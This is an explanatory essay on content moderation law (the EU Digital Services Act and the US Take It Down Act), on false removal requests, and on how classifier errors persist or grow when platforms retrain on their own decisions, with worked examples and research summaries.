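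Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and accuracy. They must be independent of the platforms, but the article does not list independence from governments as a condition. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status. Trusted flaggers must also publish yearly counts of their notices and of what the platforms did about them. They need not report how many removals the platforms later reversed, although that number would be a better measure of accuracy.

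Article 23 is the main deterrent to false notices. If someone frequently sends plainly unfounded notices, a platform must, after a warning, stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what the person intended.

A user who sends 40 false notices about gay bars in a month therefore risks losing the ability to report, but 40 users who send one each do not, because none of them has done so frequently. The penalty would also do little to deter someone who has spare accounts or is paid for each success, as one person reportedly was for copyright complaints in Albania.

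Article 23 covers notices alleging that content is illegal, but many reports allege only that a post breaks the platform's own rules. If the hostile user taps an ordinary "report" button and selects "nudity", the article does not appear to require any penalty, however often he does it. The bar can still demand reasons for a removal and appeal it, because those rights also cover removals under the platform's terms.

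Techdirt, a technology news site, argues that laws such as the Digital Services Act often assume that nearly everyone reports content in good faith. In November 2024, the internet company Cloudflare labeled Techdirt a phishing site after a single false report, which nobody had read because staff were processing a backlog in bulk. Cloudflare apologized and fixed the mistake within hours. The criticism is a little unfair to the EU law, because lawmakers included Article 23 to deal with dishonest reports. But that article applies to frequent offenders, so it would not have stopped an attacker who needed only one report.

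### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small ones, to publish how many appeals they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The share of successful appeals is not a reliable measure of a platform's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly removed users who appeal. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, then

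reversal rate = *e*·*a* / (*e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*)

Two platforms can reverse the same share of appeals even if one has an error rate more than fourteen times as high as the other's. For example, each might remove 100,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly. The first platform removes 2,000 posts wrongly. A fifth of those users appeal, compared with 1 percent of the users whose posts did break a rule, so it receives 400 justified appeals and 980 unjustified ones, and reverses 29 percent. The second platform removes 29,000 posts wrongly, and 1 percent of the affected users appeal, whether or not they broke a rule. It also reverses 29 percent of appeals.

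After 7 October 2023, Meta admitted a mistake in 23 percent of 7amleh's appeals. That figure could overstate Meta's error rate for Palestinian posts, because 7amleh probably pursued cases it thought it could win. It could also understate the rate if Meta's reviewers often repeated the original mistake.

A falling number of mistakes can also be misleading. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that it continued to reduce enforcement mistakes in the United States that quarter. If a platform removes half as many posts, it will make half as many wrong removals even if its classifiers are no more accurate. The error rate can only be estimated from a random sample of all removals.

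### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. The duty covers public sites and apps that mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish such images. Email services are exempt.

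A request must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, contact information, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details. The person shown can authorize someone else to file the request. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

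The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In its guide for businesses, the FTC warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. But the Act protects a platform from legal claims over the removal of a lawful image if the platform removed it in good faith because the circumstances made it look unlawful.

This gives platforms a strong reason to remove images when in doubt. If leaving up a disputed photo carried a 1 percent chance of the full penalty, the expected cost would be about $531, while the Act sets no penalty for wrongly removing the photo.

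The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves unclear how much a platform has to check. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a "valid" request could mean any request that contains the required information, or only one about an image that really is non-consensual. On the first reading, a completed form would be enough to force a removal. But the protection from legal claims suggests that some checking is needed, because it depends on circumstances that make the image look unlawful, which a platform cannot judge without some review.

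Suppose a trans performer posts a nude photo of herself on a site that allows nudity, and a hostile user files a removal request in her name, claiming that she never consented. She could quickly correct this, but the Take It Down Act does not require the site to ask her before it removes the photo or to consider her objection afterward. Under US copyright law, the person who posted the material can dispute a claim by filing a counter-notice, and the platform generally restores the material unless the claimant sues. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent procedure and sets no penalty for the hostile user's lie.

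### Speed for victims and the risk of abuse

Supporters of the law have a strong argument for speed, because an intimate image can spread to other accounts within hours and platforms were often slow to act when no law set a deadline. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-generated nude images far more quickly after copyright reports than after reports under its own policy. A company that can act quickly on a copyright claim can presumably also act quickly on a report from a victim of intimate image abuse.

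When enforcement began, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that anyone can be a target "in the age of AI" and that this is worse when children are involved (FTC, 2026). Some platforms also supported the law. A Meta executive said in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that the company had already been complying for several months.

Critics mostly accept the law's aim but object to its lack of safeguards. In May 2026, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called the combination of a short deadline, no required appeal and no penalty for bad-faith requests "a recipe for rampant abuse". It describes queer and trans people and sex workers as especially vulnerable. It adds that President Trump vowed to use the law against unflattering posts about himself, and that the FTC's leaders have pursued what it calls an anti-LGBTQ and anti-porn agenda. An agency with those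 priorities could press platforms to remove more, and the Act gives it no power to punish them for removing too much. Before enforcement began, CyberScoop reported that experts had questions about the agency's priorities and resources.

The same Techdirt article acknowledges that the law could do a lot of good. Victims often fear that an employer or a new partner will find the images whenever they search for their name. The writer, who has studied AI-generated abuse images, adds that victims may struggle to keep up because AI can quickly produce many different pictures, each needing its own request.

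Copying the counter-notice from copyright law could make things worse for people whose intimate images are posted without their consent. A man who had posted pictures of his former partner could dispute her request, and she would have to sue him to keep them offline. A safer procedure would keep the image down while the platform investigated, and restore it only if the poster could show that they were the person in it or had that person's consent. A performer whose own photo was falsely reported might wait a few days for it to be restored, but she would still have a remedy.

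The evidence since May concerns enforcement more than abuse of the law. Shortly before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to 15 major companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC also sent warnings to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools create fake nude images. In June, according to ZwillGen, the Justice Department announced a criminal case against websites that had allegedly published such images, and it seized their domain names. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that had missed the 48-hour deadline. The Act provides no comparable complaint process for people whose lawful photos a platform has removed.

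None of this shows how many requests were false, and the law does not require platforms to count them. Techdirt asked platforms to publish by the end of 2026 how many requests they had received, rejected and later reversed. A count of reversals would be useful, but it would miss most mistakes on a platform with no appeal process.

### Restored posts and uncorrected labels

If the bar in Brussels wins its appeal, the platform has to restore the flyer, but the Digital Services Act's articles on notices and appeals do not mention the data used to train classifiers. If the flyer stays labelled as a violation in that data, the classifier may flag the bar's next flyer, and the bar will have to appeal again. Roblox adds overturned decisions to its training set, but neither law would require another platform to do so.

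Article 34 of the EU law requires the largest platforms to assess at least once a year how their services might harm rights such as free expression and non-discrimination. They must consider their moderation systems, their data practices and "intentional manipulation of their service". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures against these risks, which can include testing and adapting algorithms. A regulator could argue that a platform fails in this duty if it keeps training on labels it knows are wrong. The argument would be strongest if the errors mostly affected one group, but a platform could contest it because the articles do not mention training labels.

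In the United States, a mistake can also spread between platforms. The FTC encourages platforms to use hashing, which gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can detect it if someone uploads it again. It also suggests sharing the fingerprints with services that other platforms use. If the false request against the performer succeeded, sharing the fingerprint could get her photo blocked on sites that had never received a request. The Act does not require anyone to withdraw a fingerprint after discovering the error. The damage would be limited to copies of that photo, whereas a false training label can also affect how a classifier labels new pictures.

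In eight recommendations for the EFF, York and McSherry argue that automated systems should help human moderators instead of replacing them. They ask companies to check these systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and to hold outside vendors to the same standards. They also want users to be able to explain the context of a post when they appeal, and a human to decide the appeal. This goes further than the EU's rule, which requires human supervision. York and McSherry oppose laws that effectively force platforms to automate moderation. The Take It Down Act may come close to doing so for large platforms, because finding copies of an image within 48 hours would be difficult without software.

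None of the eight recommendations explicitly calls for companies to correct training labels after a successful appeal. York and McSherry also warn lawmakers against dictating technical choices to favor or disfavor particular speech. A neutral rule could avoid that problem by requiring platforms to stop training on a label once they reverse the decision behind it, but letting them choose how. Platforms would not have to relabel the post as permitted, which matters because hostile users can also win appeals they should have lost. But a classifier that had already learned from the old label would not improve until the platform retrained it.

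## How errors grow when a classifier is retrained on its own decisions

When a platform retrains a classifier on its own uncorrected removals, the new version can repeat the old mistakes and add new ones, even without an attacker.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each write 100,000 posts a month, and 5 percent of each group's posts break a rule. The classifier catches 80 percent of each group's violations, but it wrongly flags 2 percent of group A's harmless posts and 4 percent of group B's, perhaps because its original training data linked B's name with abuse. It therefore flags 5,900 posts from group A (4,000 violations and 1,900 harmless posts) and 7,800 from group B (4,000 violations and 3,800 harmless posts). If the platform treats every flag as a correct label, it will record violation rates of 5.9 percent for A and 7.8 percent for B, although the true rates are equal.

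We can follow this for another round by assuming that the new posts resemble the old ones and that the new classifier copies the old classifier's labels imperfectly. It flags 80 percent of the posts that classifier would have flagged, plus 2 percent of the remaining posts in group A and 4 percent of those in group B. We also assume that these copying errors don't depend on whether a post broke the rule.

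| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of violations | 5% | 5% |
| Posts flagged, first classifier | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Posts flagged, second classifier | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| False positive rate, first classifier | 2% | 4% |
| False positive rate, second classifier | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Violations caught, first classifier | 80% | 80% |
| Violations caught, second classifier | 64% | 65% |

The second classifier flags more posts than the first but catches fewer violations, and the gap between the groups has grown from 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

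The errors grow only if retraining adds new ones. A classifier that copied its labels perfectly would keep flagging 5.9 and 7.8 percent, however many times it was retrained. Real classifiers probably fall between these two cases, because a model trained on millions of labels will closely copy a consistent mistake, such as always flagging a certain greeting. It is therefore safer to predict that errors will persist than that they will grow.

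### What random review changes

Suppose that after the first round, reviewers randomly select 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged posts from each group and judge them all correctly. They would find about 678 violations among the flagged posts and 11 among the unflagged ones in group A, and about 513 and 11 in group B. Scaling these counts up to all the posts gives a violation rate of 5 percent for each group, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the apparent difference between the groups disappears.

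If the reviewers checked only flagged posts, they would find a violation rate of 4 percent in each group, because they would never see the violations the classifier had missed. The comparison between groups would still be fair, but only because the classifier misses the same share of violations in both. If it caught 80 percent of violations in group A and 40 percent in group B, reviewers would conclude from the same check that group B broke the rule half as often as group A.

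The correct labels also have to make up enough of the training data to matter. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that learn from a mixture of human labels and their predecessors' predictions. They proved that, under certain assumptions,

total growth in bias ≤ ((*m* + *k*)/*m*) · *δ*

Here *m* is the number of new human labels in each round, *k* is the number of new labels from the model, and *δ* is the most that the model's bias can differ from that of its training data after one round of training. If people supply half the labels, the limit is 2*δ*. If they supply 2 percent, it is 50*δ*, which may be too loose to be useful. The proof assumes that people label a random sample, so moderators who see only flagged posts don't provide the same protection.

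A classifier that always picks the more likely answer can have a large *δ*. Suppose 60 percent of the messages containing a certain word are abusive, and the classifier can't tell them from the friendly ones. It will flag every message with the word, and all of them will be labeled abusive in the next round's data. A platform could avoid this by storing the score of 0.6 as the label instead of "violation".

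In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a simple image classifier stayed stable, but gender bias grew in a system that labeled people's activities in photographs, and toxicity grew in generated text. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of classifiers in which each learned from the previous one's labels, much as in the example of groups A and B. They found that unfairness could arise even when only the labels changed. When they also replaced the images with generated ones, accuracy on a dataset of faces fell by 15 percent and the minority group vanished from the data. That result is less relevant to a platform, because it receives new posts from real people every day.

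Operators could easily miss the early stages of such a loop. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were trained repeatedly on their own text, demographic gaps widened while the usual measures of quality held steady or improved.

### Removed posts and missing evidence

A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to show that past decisions are a poor test of a new model, because outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released.

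Moderation has a similar problem. If a filter blocks a joke, friends can't react to it, and the platform gets no evidence that it was harmless. But unlike the defendant's return to court, the joke still exists, so a reviewer can read it at any time. The platform can't recover the missing reactions, but it can fill the rest of the gap by choosing which posts people review.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that platforms commonly send reviewers only the posts with middling scores, so reviewers never label the posts the classifier is most confident about. If the classifier gives a community's greeting a score of 0.95, it will keep removing the greeting, and the reviewers' labels will never include a correction.

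Reviewers can't read every post. Lykouris and Weng cite figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Their algorithm reserves a little of the reviewers' time for learning. When it has too few human labels to know whether a type of post should stay up, it puts one example at the front of the queue, and it never has more than one such post waiting. Because the algorithm counts only human labels as evidence, a reviewer would eventually read the greeting. Lykouris and Weng prove that the method is close to optimal over time, but they assume that reviewers are always right, and a reviewer who didn't know the greeting could confirm the mistake.

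Statistical corrections can also help, depending on how the platform chooses which posts to label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers the true figures under two assumptions: among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption often fails because people's own predictions determine which cases get labels. Random review satisfies both assumptions by design.

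### Runaway loops in policing

Even accurate records can mislead a system that uses them to decide where to look. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagined one police officer responsible for two districts. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in one district and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

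When crime is equally common in both districts, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second district.

Crime reports from residents reduce the problem because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. Under the paper's formula, if these reports carry half the weight, the district with 10 percent gets 46 percent of patrols, close to the 48 percent its share of crime would justify. If they carry 5 percent of the weight, it gets 29 percent.

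Ensign and colleagues' correction discards more of the records from places the police visit more often. If the officer goes to one district on 90 percent of days, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn model sent all patrols to the district that should have received 56.7 percent, while the corrected one settled near that share. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

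A moderation team would create the same loop if it assigned reviewers to communities according to how many violations past reviews had found there. To correct for this, it could give more weight to labels from rarely checked communities, so that a post with a 1 in 100 chance of review counted ten times as much as one with a 1 in 10 chance. The urn model fits automatic scoring less well, because a classifier can score every post, not just a selection. The urn model also assumes that residents' reports are honest, but false reports on a social platform could strengthen the loop.

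### When badly served users leave

People whose posts keep disappearing may give up on a platform, and then their harmless posts are missing from the next training set. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this as

users next round = current users × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round and lose a share of their users equal to the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10 percent error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 20 percent error rate settles at 5,000. Training for the best average result then favors the larger group and can raise the smaller group's error rate further. In one simulation, the model began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Chance differences accumulated, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared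 from the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system on about 1,000 online workers, who typed out tweets in either African American English or standard American English and said whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. With ordinary training, the system did worse on the African American English tweets. A method that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst raised the share of workers typing those tweets who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent, while doing slightly worse for the others. The workers were only copying the tweets, so their answers may not reflect how speakers of the dialect would react.

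In content moderation, a group's name could look more hostile as its members leave the platform. If members write 900 harmless posts naming the group and attackers write 100 abusive ones, 10 percent of the posts are abusive. If half the members leave and the attackers stay, the share rises to about 18 percent, even when every post is labeled correctly.

It's unclear how often people leave a platform because it keeps removing their harmless posts. A nightclub that finds its customers on Instagram may stay because it has nowhere else to go. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, in which filtering changed how visible offensive posts were but not how users behaved. But repeatedly removing people's harmless posts gives them a stronger reason to leave than filtering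 offensive ones does.

The remedy also has a serious weakness on a platform with trolls, because it would give their examples extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, since the model handles both badly. The defenses that Ju and colleagues tested against trolls instead discard users who often disagree with the model, which can silence a real minority. With either method, a platform still needs to find out who its users are and what their messages mean.

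### When retraining settles

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a general theory of this. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A moderation classifier can similarly change which words people use, who keeps posting and which labels the platform collects.

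The theory calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from using it. Retraining such a model returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* measures how much the data changes when the model changes. *γ* measures how sharply the model's loss, its penalty for errors, curves upward around its lowest point, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove at least about 97 percent of the distance.

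If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose trolls use a code word only while the classifier allows it. Once the classifier blocks the word, they drop it, and the new data contains only innocent uses. The next classifier allows the word again and the trolls return. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. Modern moderation classifiers are mostly neural networks, whose loss generally lacks the required curvature. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but data also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as new slang or the start of a war.

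Retraining can settle on a bad classifier. If the assumptions about groups A and B held forever, it would settle with 9.1 percent of group A's posts flagged and 16.7 percent of group B's. The classifier would then flag violations and harmless posts equally often, so its flags would be useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, in some cases, the only model that retraining leaves unchanged is the worst possible one for the data it produces. Operators should therefore still check the classifier against independent labels after retraining stops changing it.

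### Evidence from real moderation systems

The best evidence from a live system for one step of the loop comes from Wikipedia, where software flags possibly damaging edits and volunteers decide whether to undo them. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compared edits that scored just above the flagging thresholds with edits that scored just below them, across 23 language editions. These edits should be nearly identical in quality, so a sudden jump at a threshold in how often volunteers undo them is probably due to the flag.

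| Editors | Flag | Undone just below the threshold | Undone just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | "Maybe damaging" | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | "Maybe damaging" | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | "Likely damaging" | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | "Likely damaging" | 15.5% | 44.5% |

If Wikipedia used these decisions as training labels, the classifier would partly learn from its own flags. But the extra reversals were not necessarily mistakes. Other editors were slightly less likely to dispute the reversal of an unregistered user's edit when the edit was flagged "likely damaging". The flags narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors but widened the gap between editors with and without a profile page, because the "maybe damaging" flag had a much larger effect on those without one. The study did not test what happens after retraining.

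Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has gone further towards a closed loop. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes Kuaishou's moderation model, KuaiMod, which keeps updating from user feedback and uses a lower rate of user reports as a sign of better moderation. This goal is risky on its own because users cannot report a video that the model has already removed. If hostile users often reported a group's harmless videos, the model could lower the report rate by removing those videos.

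Other developers use or propose human review between a model's decisions and its later training or reference data. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system in which past cases vote on new posts. The system stores its own decisions separately, and moderators audit a sample of them against the current policy as part of deciding what to add to the case library. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), about a tool for monitoring the messaging app Telegram, suggests asking users to rate every post in a sample, so that feedback doesn't come only from posts they chose to correct. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small moderation model, proposes using moderators' decisions and appeals in future versions.

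None of these studies tracks a platform's error rates for different groups through several rounds of retraining. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates repeated feedback, but its moderator adjusts its interventions and doesn't retrain a classifier on their results. So there is still no direct evidence that retraining has made over-blocking worse on a real platform. A platform could test this by keeping its old classifiers and running them all on the same randomly chosen, human-labeled posts from each group.

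### Equal false positive rates or equally reliable flags

A platform that measures a gap between groups also has to decide what equal treatment would mean. It might want harmless posts from every group to face the same risk of a flag, or it might want a flag to be equally reliable whichever group it concerns. When the true rates of abuse differ, it generally can't have both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the reason from the definitions:

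false positive rate = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) · ((1 − precision)/precision) · recall

where *p* is the true share of violations. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary posts are abusive, compared with 10 percent of posts that name a group under attack. If the classifier has 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall for both, its false positive rate is 1.1 percent for ordinary posts and 2.2 percent for posts that name the group. The group's members would lose twice as large a share of their harmless posts about themselves because other people attack them more often.

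With a more accurate classifier for posts that name the group, the platform could lower the false positive rate for those posts to 1.1 percent and keep the same recall. Precision would then rise to 89 percent, so a flag on one of those posts would be more reliable than a flag on an ordinary post. If precision stayed at 80 percent with the same 1.1 percent false positive rate, recall would have to fall to 38 percent, leaving the group exposed to much more abuse.

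*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions. A score of 0.7, for example, should mean a 70 percent chance of a violation in every group, harmless cases should have the same average score in every group, and so should violations. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate of violations. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

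Which measure a platform should equalize across groups depends on what a flag does. If software removes posts without review, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive silences someone who broke no rule. If a flag only sends a post to a reviewer, equal precision matters more, because the reviewer can then treat a flag the same way for every group. People under attack also have a strong interest in equal recall. The platform should check the actual rates as well as the gap between groups, because it could close a gap in false positive rates by flagging more harmless posts from everyone else.

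A platform should also check that the true violation rates differ before it calls a gap in wrongly flagged posts mathematically unavoidable. In the example, the random review would show that groups A and B break the rule equally often, but the platform's own records would show violation rates of 5.9 and 7.8 percent because of the classifier's errors. That false difference might seem to justify flagging more of group B's harmless posts.
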